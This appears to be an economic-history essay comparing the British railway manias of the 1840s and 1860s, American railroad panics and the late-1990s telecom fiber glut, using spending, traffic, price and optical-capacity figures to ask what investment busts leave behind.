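The best-known casualty was George Hudson, whose frauds came to light in early 1849. Many people blamed him for the whole disaster, but Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the losses for a while and did not cause them. Construction costs stayed at around £35,000 a mile even after the crash, when shareholders were watching closely and had begun to employ professional accountants. Arthur Smith, a pamphleteer, had claimed in 1848 that railways made no profits and paid their dividends out of new investors' money. But the big companies were still paying dividends in the early 1850s, though smaller ones than before, when there was very little new money.

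Holders of ordinary shares lost the most, especially those with nothing left to invest. The novelist Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her £50 shares in one of Hudson's lines, once worth £120, were now worth £20. People who had sold or leased their lines to larger companies usually did very well, as did those who had lent money or bought preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything. The Spectator's *Railways*, published in June 1856, reported that capital in leased lines earned 4.9%, loans and preference shares 4.4%, and those ordinary shares that paid a dividend 4.1%. Another £12.8 million of ordinary shares paid nothing.

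Landowners and lawyers also gained. Galton estimated that land and compensation made up 18% of construction spending, and parliamentary and legal expenses 6%. If those shares apply to all the money railways had raised by 1858, landowners received nearly £60 million, and lawyers and parliamentary agents about £20 million.

British railways almost never went bankrupt before 1866, so control passed to bigger companies mainly by merger and lease. The East Anglian, for example, was formed by merging three small lines, and became part of the Great Eastern in 1862. In 1858 alone, Parliament passed 18 acts allowing companies to combine by amalgamation, sale or lease. According to richardjohnbr, the mergers of the late 1840s and a clearing house that handled traffic between companies helped railways use their advantages in freight. In 1852, freight brought in more money than passengers for the first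 time.

### The 1860s: how to build railways when nobody wants the shares

Ordinary railway shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850 and only 3.06% in 1858, about the same as a safe government bond. In *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, Odlyzko (2024) sums up the position in 1860: "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." Towns without a line feared being left behind. Investors were happy to buy railway bonds and preference shares, which had paid almost 5% with practically no defaults, but Parliament generally limited loans to a quarter of a company's capital, so companies had to raise the rest in other ways.

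*The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes how lawyers and building contractors found ways around this problem. Until 1858, promoters had to show Parliament contracts from people who had agreed to buy three-quarters of the shares. After that, a deposit of 8% was enough. In 1861 a lawyer named Robert Baxter persuaded parliamentary officials that the deposit could be in anyone's name. A bank or insurance company could then lend the deposit at little risk, because it remained the legal owner. This meant a few local people could seek permission for a railway and lose only a couple of thousand pounds if Parliament refused.

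If Parliament approved its line, the company had permission to build but no money. It paid a contractor in its own bonds and shares, and the contractor borrowed against them. Contractors charged high prices, partly because each bank or dealer that handled these securities wanted a discount for the risk. One popular security was the Lloyd's bond, which the barrister John Horatio Lloyd devised in about 1860. A law of 1844 had banned railways from borrowing cash on unsecured notes, but the courts accepted Lloyd's bonds because they were promises to pay for particular goods or services. Some companies got around the ban by pretending to buy the goods.

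The promoters' best hope was to sell to an established railway. A new line linking towns on two companies' networks could take traffic from either, so both had a reason to buy it. Many companies bought such lines, and their shareholders paid for railways they had never wanted.

This burst of construction cost about £170 million, roughly as much as the mania of the 1840s, though the economy was much larger by then. The network grew from 10,433 miles in 1860 to 15,537 in 1870. It reached its greatest extent, about 20,000 miles, around 1914, so about half of the mileage that Britain added after 1860 was financed within a few years. Railways had also added 3,800 miles in the 1850s, even though ordinary shares were out of favor throughout the decade.

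Preference shares outstanding rose from £68 million in 1860 to £159 million in 1870, while ordinary shares rose only from £191 million to £229 million. Each pound of preference shares therefore had less ordinary capital beneath it to absorb losses, but buyers thought the shares were as safe as they had been in the 1850s.

In May 1866 the large London finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed. William Newmarch, a leading economic statistician, concluded the next year that the main cause was the "unsound and extravagant" financing of railways and their contractors. Early in 1867 investors discovered how much trouble the big railways had been hiding, and share prices fell almost as far as they had in the 1866 panic. The government had helped the Bank of England contain the first panic but refused to intervene in the second. In *Bagehot's giant bubble failure*, Odlyzko (2024) sides with Newmarch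 but acknowledges that most modern scholars disagree and that nobody has precise figures for most of the money involved.

The industry as a whole came through quite well. Its earnings fell from 4.37% of capital in 1865 to 4.01% in 1867 and recovered to 4.83% by 1872. The three bursts of construction do not fit neatly into theories, such as Perez's, in which each technology has one frenzy and one crash.

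### Was the crash of the 1840s harmless?

Broadly, investors lost their money and Britain got its railways. Odlyzko told Transformer that the crash did not hurt the economy too badly because the losses fell on individual investors and not on the major banks. This is largely right, but there were several downsides.

The clearest harm was to the people who built the lines. According to Galton, railway construction employed 188,177 people in May 1848 and 58,884 in June 1850. Railways already in service hired fewer than 8,000 extra staff over the same period.

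A severe financial panic also broke out in the autumn of 1847, when the government told the Bank of England to break the law and lend freely. *The Times* blamed the railways for draining money from trade. Bad harvests were also to blame, and the Irish famine and the European revolutions of 1848 came in the same few years, so it is hard to say how much damage the railways did. National income fell by 12% in money terms between 1847 and 1850, but wholesale prices fell by 24%, so output was probably no lower in 1850 than in 1847. A quarter-century of rapid growth began at about that time, and historians still argue about how much of it was due to the railways.

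Some places waited a long time for a railway, or never got one. By the end of 1858, companies had formally abandoned 1,610 miles of authorized line, and Galton thought another 2,773 miles would probably never be built. Not all of this was a loss, since many of the projects would have duplicated other lines.

Duplicate lines were probably the most lasting harm. The economist Mark Casson designed an alternative network that could have given Britain the same service on the eve of the First World War with 25% to 35% less track and cost. Casson thinks a modest change of policy in 1845–46 could have achieved similar savings. Odlyzko doubts it, because almost everyone at the time expected most of the revenue to come from passengers traveling the whole length of a line and overlooked the importance of local journeys. He also points out that if investors in the 1860s had understood their prospects,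 they would have built very little, and Parliament would have taken a long time to find another way to pay for railways.

Nobody can say how large Britain's railway network would have been in 1860 without the mania. The railways were also lucky that the economy began to boom just as the new lines opened, and track lasts long enough to remain usable until demand grows. Still, the British case shows that use of a technology can double in the decade after a crash, even while investors shun the industry's shares.

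### The American panics

American railroads relied much more on debt than British railways did, and their busts were rougher. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, reports that more than a hundred railroads went bankrupt after Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873. The boom had been international, and Edwards (2026), in *The year the bubble burst*, reports that the losses led to waves of bank failures and recessions. The American depression lasted until 1879. According to the investment firm Alhambra Partners, the panic of 1893 began with a shortage of gold that cut off credit. That panic hit railroads because they had borrowed so much.

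American track nevertheless grew more than fivefold between the end of the Civil War and 1900, according to Lubben's figures. Freight rates fell over the same period, but so did prices in general, so it is hard to attribute cheaper transport to the bankruptcies.

The British and American railway networks both kept growing after investors lost their money, but the effects on the companies and the wider economy differed. A British railway with too little revenue could cut the dividend on its ordinary shares, but an American railroad that had borrowed most of its capital had to pay interest or face bankruptcy proceedings, and its banks and bondholders suffered too. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told Transformer that the way AI companies now depend on one another's investment reminds her of the American railroad boom before 1873.

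## The telecom and dot-com collapse: spending, prices, traffic and owners

Like the American railroads before them, the telecom carriers of the late 1990s built with borrowed money. The industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares then lost $4 trillion in value, according to Columbia University economist Noam (2006). The dot-coms, companies that sold goods or services over the internet, failed at about the same time. They built very little that could outlast them, though people often treat the two collapses as one event.

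### Two busts at once

*Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) estimates real investment at $10–20 billion in the dot-com bubble and $150 billion, or 1.5% of a year's GDP, in the American telecom bubble. It puts investment in the British railway mania of the 1840s at 40% of a year's GDP. Telecom took more investment than the dot-coms because carriers had to dig trenches across a continent, while a dot-com needed an office, some computers and a lot of advertising.

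Spending records support the telecom estimate. In *U.S. Broadband Investment Continued Upswing in 2018*, written for the trade association USTelecom, Brogan (2019) added up the capital spending of American phone, wireless and cable companies. The companies spent $133 billion more from 1998 to 2001 than they would have at the 1997 rate.

Odlyzko considers the dot-coms a "roaring success" for society, because Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failed companies had invested. This comparison excludes shareholders' losses. Many people who bought dot-com shares at the peak lost heavily, but much of their money had gone to whoever sold them the shares. He thinks the telecom investment in long-distance fiber, about $100 billion, was mostly wasted.

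### The belief that traffic doubled every 100 days

Yochi Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the carriers' central error to UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. In 1997 UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, estimated that traffic on its network was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 the Commerce Department, relying only on WorldCom, repeated the claim as a fact about the whole internet. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom conceded that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown so fast, but denied intending to mislead anyone.

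The claim had been roughly true for a while. *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, which Odlyzko wrote in 1998 with Kerry Coffman, his colleague at AT&T, estimated that traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the public. In 1997 growth fell back to about 100% a year, its rate in the early 1990s. Compounding makes the difference enormous:

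| Traffic doubles every | After one year | After three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.5-fold | 2,000-fold | 3.9 million-fold |
| Three months | 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 16.8 million-fold |
| Year | 2-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |

A carrier that built for three years of doubling every 100 days would therefore have about 250 times the capacity it needed.

Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic, as Odlyzko did in *Internet growth*. The government-funded backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months would have raised that to about 240 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have been receiving 1.5 megabits per second around the clock. Most people had modems that could receive at most 0.028 megabits per second, and they used them for less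 than an hour a day.

Odlyzko used "doubling" to mean growth of 70% to 150% a year. His own estimate rested on weaker evidence than the figures for 1994, because most internet providers kept their traffic secret, but networks that did publish data fitted the pattern. Traffic on the link from the United States to Switzerland's academic network grew by 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. When the network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic briefly grew faster, then returned to its usual growth rate.

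*Some Applications Of Bandwidth Estimation* (Odlyzko, 2003) describes a second mistake by carriers. They applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the entire long-distance network, although the internet used only a tenth of that network's bandwidth in 1997. The first three columns of the table are Odlyzko's, and the last is derived from them.

| Use of US long-distance bandwidth | Share at end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
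|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold. If internet traffic, initially a tenth of the total, had grown tenfold each year, it alone would have raised total demand about 1,000-fold.

A company could forecast traffic correctly and still fail. Odlyzko recalled on a mailing list for network operators that Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, assumed traffic would grow by 100% a year. It counted on the scarcity of cable-laying ships and permits to keep competitors out. Competitors entered the market anyway, encouraged by the much higher growth rates that everyone else was quoting, and Global Crossing went bankrupt.

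### How supply grew 500-fold

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, demand for long-distance bandwidth in the United States grew fourfold, while potential supply grew about 500-fold. Odlyzko attributes a factor of five to new fiber and a factor of 100 to wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), which sends separate data on many colors of light through one fiber. A system with 80 colors, each carrying 10 gigabits per second, could send 800 gigabits per second through a single fiber. In mid-2002, the internet links between New York and Washington, the busiest route, had a capacity of about 140 gigabits per second.

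This 500-fold increase was in potential capacity, because a fiber carries nothing until someone installs lasers and other electronics at its ends. Fiber without this equipment is called dark, and fiber with it is called lit. Some dark fiber is a sign of good planning. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that digging is so expensive, and glass so cheap, that it makes sense to lay cables of up to 432 strands and add the electronics for a few colors of light at a time.

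*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concluded that the physical building of networks was not excessive, which seems to contradict accounts of overbuilding. It found signs of excessive entry only when it included routes that carriers swapped with or leased from one another. The contradiction may arise partly because the study measured miles of route, and a mile of route with 432 strands contains 432 miles of fiber. Carriers could build a reasonable number of routes and still own far more fiber than they could use. They also built mainly between the same big cities. The Telecommunications Industry Association calculated that backbone fiber grew fivefold from 1997 to 2000, while total fiber deployment grew only 1.5-fold, according to Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity*.

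Equipment makers lent some of their customers the money to buy their products. In 1998, for example, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that sold wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. Suppose a manufacturer spends $60 million making equipment and sells it for $100 million to a carrier that borrows the whole price from the manufacturer. The manufacturer reports a $40 million profit, but it hasn't yet received any cash. If the carrier fails after repaying only $20 million, the manufacturer has lost $40 million. This lending made demand for equipment look stronger than it was, and when carriers failed, their suppliers lost future orders as well as money they had lent.

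### The fall in spending

In Brogan's figures, capital spending fell 52%, from $118.1 billion in 2000 to $57.0 billion in 2003, which was about its 1996 level. By 2018 it had recovered only to $80.0 billion, even without adjusting for inflation.

The cuts fell mostly on wired carriers. Their capital spending fell 64% in two years, from $73.8 billion in 2001 to $26.8 billion in 2003, according to the editions of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Capital Expenditures* published in 2003 and 2005. Wireless carriers cut their spending by only about an eighth, from $24.0 billion to $21.0 billion. Light Reading's *CLEC Fiber Still Growing* reports that a group of 37 local companies that competed with the old telephone monopolies laid 4.65 million kilometers of fiber in 2001 and 80% less in 2002.

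More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, according to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. But the industry's customers hardly cut back. This table combines Brogan's spending figures with estimates from Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Telecom service revenue ($ billion) | Internet backbone traffic in December (terabytes a month) | Home and business broadband lines in December (million) |
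|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 65.0 | 231 | 2,500–4,000 | |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 246 | 5,000–8,000 | |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 269 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.8 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 293 | 20,000–35,000 | 7.1 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 302 | 40,000–70,000 | 12.8 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 294 | 80,000–140,000 | 19.9 |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 300 | 140,000–250,000 | 27.0 |

All figures are for the United States. Between 2000 and 2003, capital spending halved, revenue rose slightly, traffic grew about sevenfold and broadband lines nearly quadrupled. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko therefore concludes that the crash occurred among the industry's suppliers rather than in its services.

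### Was only 2.7% of the fiber in use?

The best-known statistic about the glut is that Americans were using only 2.7% of their fiber in 2002. It comes from Dreazen's article, which credited the research firm TeleGeography and described the figure only as the share of "installed fiber" that was "actually being used". This sounds like a count of lit strands, but it could also mean a share of the capacity those strands might provide. TeleGeography had published a similar figure for a different measure in August 2002, when it estimated that business internet connections amounted to less than 3% of lit long-distance bandwidth, according to WHTop's *TeleGeography Releases Metro Fiber Data* (2002).

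Other estimates from the period vary widely. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, from June 2001, put the active share of fiber at 5%, while the Telecommunications Industry Association cited estimates that 25% of backbone fiber was lit. The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers used an average of 3% of their capacity in March 2001, but raised its estimate to 10.7% for 2002, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*. Laser Focus World cites a TeleGeography estimate that only 10% of fibers carried traffic and that 10% of the channels in those fibers were lit.

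Many of these figures could describe the same cable. Suppose it has 100 strands, of which ten are lit, and each lit strand has room for 80 colors but uses eight. Then 10% of the fiber is lit, but carriers are using only 1% of the channels the cable could provide. If those channels are 12% full on average, traffic uses about 0.1% of the cable's potential capacity.

Even a sensibly built network would look underused on the last of these measures. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (2003) reports that internet backbones ran at 10% to 15% of capacity on average, and companies' private lines at 3% to 5%, compared with more than 30% for the telephone network. Data arrives in bursts, and people pay for capacity that is idle most of the time so that the network responds quickly when they need it. Most long-distance fiber was dark in 2002, but the 2.7% figure can't show how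 much of that fiber was a mistake.

### Prices

Dreazen reported that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the two years before his article, which would be 88% in total. TeleGeography found a smaller drop in the price of leasing long-distance lines, 70% over two years, according to Light Reading. The Deseret News reported that the price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell 85%, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

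These prices are to be expected when equipment is already in the ground and its owners are desperate for cash. In Internet News' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, TeleGeography analyst Stephan Beckert said he thought short-term costs and "the fear of bankruptcy court" were setting prices. Bankruptcy could make things worse for the companies that avoided it, because competitors that had shed their debts could afford to charge less.

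But prices soon stopped plunging. From April 2002 the rent for a standard line between New York and London rose slightly each month, and prices on most major American routes fell by only 2% to 4% over the same period, according to Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* (2002). Dark fiber was still plentiful, but customers couldn't use it until someone paid for the electronics.

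Internet transit, which carries a network's traffic to and from the rest of the internet, continued to get cheaper. William Norton, who collected prices from network operators for many years, put the typical American price for one megabit per second at about $1,200 a month in 1998, $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010, an average fall of about 37% a year both before and after 2003. The steepest early drops came during the crash, and prices fell more slowly for a while soon afterwards. Over the whole period, the glut seems to have affected when prices fell more than how far they fell.

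### Traffic growth and the end of the spare capacity

Many people in the industry expected traffic growth to collapse along with share prices. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and by then an executive at WorldCom, told Dreazen that growth might be as low as 40% in 2003. Odlyzko's estimates imply it was closer to 75% or 80%.

Growth in the capacity of international internet links slowed much more than growth in traffic. Capacity had more than doubled every year since the invention of the web browser but grew by just under 40% in 2002, according to Light Reading's *Global Internet backbone growth slowed dramatically in 2002* (2002). Networks could cut back on new links for a while because their existing ones had so much spare capacity. On transatlantic links, carriers were using only about a quarter of even the lit capacity, according to Light Reading's *Internet Uses 85% of Bandwidth*.

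Some people denied there was a glut. Salespeople for fiber pointed out that lit capacity was much better matched to demand than dark fiber. The consulting firm TeleChoice studied 22 routes between large American cities and found 14 of them "at or near capacity". It predicted that traffic would use up most of the available bandwidth within three years, according to eWeek's *Study*. TeleChoice was probably right that some routes were busy, but carriers could send more colors of light through the fiber they had, and they laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the next decade.

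International demand for capacity grew more than 22-fold in the seven years after 2002, or about 56% a year, according to Cablefax's *TeleGeography*. In 2010, nearly 90% of the American network operators TeleGeography surveyed were still planning to add wavelengths to their fiber. Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that companies installed 19 million miles of fiber in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000. Much of the old fiber was still unused then, though nobody knew exactly how much. The glut had no single end date, because spare fiber between two big cities could not serve a town without any.

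### Did the glut make video and cloud computing possible?

Later services such as online video and cloud computing used the cheap fiber from the telecom bubble, and a popular defense of the bubble is that this fiber made them possible. Whether they needed the bubble depends on what carriers could have done with the network they already had in 1997.

If WDM raised the capacity of each fiber 100-fold by 2001, the fiber already in place in 1997 could have carried about 100 times as much traffic with new electronics. Demand in 2001 was only four times as high as in 1997, so it could have grown another 25-fold before filling that fiber. At 56% a year, the later growth rate of international demand, that would have taken about seven years, until roughly 2008. This calculation is rough because some older fiber handles many colors poorly, some routes would have filled up much sooner, and WDM might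 have improved more slowly without the boom's orders. Still, it suggests that for most of the 2000s the extra fiber laid during the bubble mattered less than the new electronics.

The cost of serving a home leads to a similar conclusion. Around 2003, the average broadband user drew about 0.01 megabits per second, averaged over the day. In *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*, Odlyzko assumed twice that usage and a monthly transit price of $100 per megabit per second. Transit then cost $2 a month per customer, when a typical broadband bill was $50. Most of the cost was in the local network, where wiring a household cost about $1,500. At Norton's 1998 price, the same transit would have cost $24 a month, so cheaper long-distance capacity did help make flat-rate broadband affordable.

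Video needed more bandwidth. If one customer in ten watched a two-megabit-per-second stream at the busiest time of day, a provider would need 0.2 megabits per second for each customer. That would have cost $20 a month per customer at Odlyzko's transit price, even at the height of the glut, and $1 at the 2010 price of $5. So prices did not fall far enough during the crash to make mass video cheap. Most of the remaining fall came later, as carriers and internet providers installed better equipment.

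Viewers also needed a fast connection at home. The number of American broadband lines grew nearly tenfold from the end of 1999 to the end of 2003, because phone and cable companies kept connecting customers throughout the bust. The fiber glut helped less with these connections. Cities also had too much fiber, but the gap between supply and demand was narrower there than on long-distance routes, as Light Reading reported in *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport*.

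Slow uploads were an obstacle to cloud computing. In *Internet evolution and misleading networking myths*, Odlyzko calculated that a home user with a typical upload speed of 0.3 megabits per second would need three months to send the contents of a 300-gigabyte disk to a data center. Spare fiber between cities would not have sped up that home connection. Odlyzko thought cloud computing had limited prospects partly because of slow uploads, but cloud companies succeeded anyway, largely by serving businesses and storing data that had never been on a home computer.

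The Swiss link is further evidence that cheap capacity does not create traffic on its own, since traffic there grew at much the same rate whether the link was congested or nearly empty. But this is only one academic network, and a lower price may matter more to customers who pay their own bills. The best case for the glut is that it brought low prices forward by a few years and gave new users access to fiber they could not have afforded to lay. Corbato and Cotter (2005), of the American university network Internet2, for example, described research institutions "aggressively" acquiring dark fiber, partly because of opportunities the downturn created.

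### Who ended up with the fiber

The Canadian carrier 360networks built a transatlantic cable for $850 million. It sold in 2003 for $18 million, about 2% of its cost, according to Odlyzko. Running it cost $10 million a year. The lit part of the cable could carry 192 gigabits per second, while all internet traffic across the Atlantic averaged about 70. The owner could have raised the cable's capacity tenfold by adding equipment. If the cable had earned $5 million a year after running costs, the return would have been 0.6% on the construction cost but 28% on the 2003 purchase price.

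Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Its network kept operating. In 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a company owned by Singapore's government, bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued all of its shares at about $400 million. Level 3, another carrier from the boom, bought the company in 2011 for about $3 billion. That price includes debt, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2003 valuation, which covers only the shares.

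Level 3 had been one of the most enthusiastic builders. Its chief executive, James Crowe, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic growth proved the country could not lay fiber fast enough. Its shares later lost more than 95% of their value, but $500 million from a group led by the investor Warren Buffett helped it avoid bankruptcy. It then bought weaker carriers, including Genuity in 2003, WilTel in 2005 and Broadwing in 2007. CenturyLink, a telephone company that had started in small towns, bought Level 3 in 2017 for about $34 billion, including debt.

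Some large users bought their own fiber. Google was looking for dark fiber by 2005 and used its own network to connect its data centers. With its own fiber, it could add capacity by installing equipment instead of renting more from a carrier. Google did not publish the prices it paid.

The industry became much more concentrated. SBC, a regional phone company, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon bought MCI, the former WorldCom, early the next year. The two largest long-distance carriers now belonged to local phone companies, which owned the expensive connections to homes and offices and had suffered much less in the crash. Noam expected the industry to become an oligopoly with repeated booms and busts. A start-up could hardly challenge the survivors by laying fiber, because they could light another strand already in the ground for far less than the cost of digging a new trench.

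## Optical and chip technology after the 2000 crash

American carriers halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, but traffic still grew about sevenfold. This growth shows only that people kept using the technology, though it is often taken as proof that the technology kept advancing. The maximum amount of data that engineers could send through a single strand of optical fiber grew much more slowly after the crash than before it. The chip industry went through the same crash, but the number of transistors that fit on a chip kept rising at about the usual rate.

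### How capacity doubled every year

Light fades as it travels through glass, so carriers have to boost the signal on long links. Until the 1990s they did this with regenerators, which turned the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on with a fresh laser. Each regenerator handled one color. On an 800-kilometer route with a boost every 80 kilometers, a carrier using 80 colors would have needed 720 regenerators, so it was cheaper to use one color and pulse it faster.

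The erbium-doped fiber amplifier, developed in the late 1980s, removed this obstacle. It is a length of fiber containing the element erbium. A laser feeds energy into the erbium atoms, and passing light makes them release that energy as more light of the same color. According to a history published by Optica, the optics society, one amplifier can boost many colors at once without mixing them, whatever their data rates, and can make up for the losses over 50 to 100 kilometers. On the same 800-kilometer route, nine amplifiers could replace the 720 regenerators.

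The first WDM systems went on sale in 1996. Hecht recalls in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that the equipment maker Ciena fitted 16 colors into the range that an erbium amplifier can boost. In early 1998 Lucent promised that by the end of the year it would offer 40 colors, each carrying four times as much data as before. Capacity is the number of colors multiplied by the data rate of each, so the two improvements compounded.

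| System | Colors | Gigabits per second per color | Total (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale in 1996 | 16 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Promised for the end of 1998 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Common design by 2002 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| On sale around 2013–15 | about 100 | up to 200 | about 20,000 |

These systems are examples, and not always the largest available. Peter Winzer, an optical engineer at Nokia Bell Labs, writes in a review of the field's first 50 years that the capacity of commercial WDM systems doubled each year for about five years during the boom.

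### Slower growth after the boom

*Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (Essiambre and Tkach, 2012) reports that the capacity of a single fiber had risen 10,000-fold in three decades, but only tenfold in the last of them. Tenfold in a decade is about 26% a year. Winzer, interviewed by Tyrrell in *Q&A*, gave a slightly lower figure of about 20% a year, compared with 100% in the 1990s.

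Growth was unusually fast during the boom, though, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the later slowdown. If capacity rose 10,000-fold in 30 years and tenfold in the last ten, it must have risen 1,000-fold in the first 20, or 41% a year. Growth still slowed compared with that average, but much less sharply.

Winzer's article in Optics & Photonics News (2015) also covers traffic, the data rate of a single color of light, and growth rates for installed fiber, which by then totaled more than 3 billion kilometers worldwide. The table lists these beside the capacity figures and Odlyzko's estimate that internet traffic roughly doubled each year in the late 1990s.

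| Growth per year | Late 1990s | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of a commercial fiber system | 100% | 20–26% |
| Data rate of a single color | 20% | 20% |
| Installed fiber, worldwide | 30% | 15% |
| Internet traffic, North America | 100% | about 60% |

Potential capacity is the amount of fiber multiplied by what the best equipment can send through each strand. On these figures, it grew 2.6-fold a year in the late 1990s and about 1.45-fold a year afterwards. Traffic grew 1.6-fold a year, so after 2000 demand was catching up with supply.

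Traffic could grow faster than the capacity of each fiber for years because carriers had so much dark fiber. At 60% a year, traffic rises about 110-fold in a decade. If each fiber can carry ten times as much by the end of the decade, carriers need about 11 times as many fibers in use, assuming they run them equally full. On many routes those fibers were already in the ground. The overbuilding therefore hid the slowdown in fiber technology from users, who got more capacity each year partly because carriers were putting existing fiber into use.

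*Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (Richardson, Fini and Nelson, 2013) points out that running several systems over parallel fibers makes cost and power consumption rise in line with capacity. Upgrading the equipment at the ends of one fiber had been much cheaper per bit.

### A pause in the laboratory

Laboratory records are a better guide than commercial systems to what engineers could do, because commercial systems can lag when demand is weak. At the Optical Fiber Communications Conference, researchers traditionally announce "hero experiments", which are attempts to send as much data as possible through one fiber.

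In March 2001, teams at Alcatel and NEC separately passed 10 terabits per second (a terabit is 1,000 gigabits). MIT Technology Review's *Fiber Crosses the 10-Trillion-Bit Barrier* reported the record and said that commercial systems usually lagged such results by only a few years. *Fiber-optic Communications* (Chung, 2018) cites the main experiments before and after it. *The coming capacity crunch* (Chraplyvy, 2009) put recent demonstrations at 32 terabits per second. *Recycled Fiber Optics* (Hecht) gives the record set in 2011. The growth rates in this table are calculated from the other columns.

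| Date | Best laboratory result cited (terabits per second, one core) | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | 1.1 | |
| March 2001 | 10.9 | 57% |
| September 2006 | 14 | 5% |
| March 2011 | 101.7 | 55% |

Two results fall between the last two rows, 25.6 terabits per second in 2007 and the 32 terabits per second that Chraplyvy mentioned. Progress almost stopped for five and a half years after the crash, then resumed at its old pace.

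Optical transmission became more efficient between 2001 and 2006, even though the record for total capacity hardly moved. NEC's 2001 experiment needed three different bands of color, each with its own type of amplifier, which would have been expensive in a real network. In September 2006 another team sent 12.3 terabits per second using only the standard band. Spectral efficiency, the number of bits per second sent in each hertz of bandwidth, rose from 1.28 in Alcatel's 2001 experiment to 3.2 in the 2006 experiment, or about 18% a year.

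Richardson and colleagues describe smoother growth, with laboratory capacity rising roughly tenfold every four years for four decades. Their trend is right about the overall direction but does not show this pause. If the record had kept to that trend after March 2001, it would have reached about 3,400 terabits per second in 2011, more than 30 times the actual figure.

The gap between laboratory and market also widened for a while. Experiments passed 1 terabit per second in 1996, and carriers could buy systems with nearly that capacity by about 2002. But the National Research Council's *Optics and Photonics* (2013) says a fiber in a land network could then carry at most 5 to 10 terabits per second, more than a decade after laboratories had reached 10. The gap then narrowed. Systems that could carry close to 20 terabits per second went on sale in 2013, six years after a laboratory had reached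 25.6, and by 2016 the largest commercial systems could carry 70.

### Less money or less need?

The bust hit the companies that did optical research. JDS Uniphase, which made lasers and other parts for fiber systems, laid off 5,000 people in April 2001, about a fifth of its staff, and later cut its workforce to less than half its peak. Attendance at the fiber conference fell from 37,806 in 2001 to 15,023 in 2003, which was still about 50% higher than in 1999. Attendance is only a rough guide to research, since many of those who stopped coming were investors and salespeople.

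Some people in the field thought the damage to research was serious. *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (National Research Council, 2006) warned that the United States could lose its lead unless it spent more on research. *Capacity Demand and Technology Challenges for Lightwave Systems* (2006) called for an urgent revival of basic research into optical components. Researchers have an interest in saying that research needs more money, but they are also the people most likely to notice when funding falls.

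In *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (2010), Robert Tkach of Bell Labs states most clearly that interest and investment in long-distance optical transmission had diminished since the market collapsed. He attributes this "largely" to the enormous capacity of WDM systems. The systems carriers installed early in the decade could each carry about as much traffic as the whole network did. So Tkach supports the claim that research money fell, but his main reason for the fall would have applied even without a financial crash.

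His comparison is only slightly exaggerated. Laser Focus World's *Fiber optics—booms, one spectacular bust, and a bright future* cites Odlyzko's estimate that American internet traffic averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002. A single fiber transmitting 80 colors of light could have carried more than twice that. Even on the busiest route, between New York and Washington, internet links growing by 60% a year would not have filled one such fiber until early 2006, and the route had many fibers.

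Carriers instead asked their suppliers for improvements that terabits per fiber does not measure. Lightwave's *Optical networking state-of-the-art report* describes carriers that could no longer afford to pursue bandwidth at any price. They wanted equipment that cost less to run and adapted to new demands without a technician's visit. Over the decade they widely installed reconfigurable switches, which let an operator remotely redirect a color of light from one route to another without converting it to electricity on the way.

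Engineers had also used up the easiest gains. Most of the surge in the 1990s came from adding more colors within the range that a single amplifier could already boost, and 80 or 100 colors nearly filled that range. The data rate of each color grew more slowly, from 2.5 gigabits per second in 1991 to 10 in 1998 and 100 at the end of 2009, or about 22% a year in both periods. The crash had no visible effect on that growth. Total capacity growth fell from 100% a year to about 20% largely because the number of colors stopped rising, so that further gains came only from the data rate of each color.

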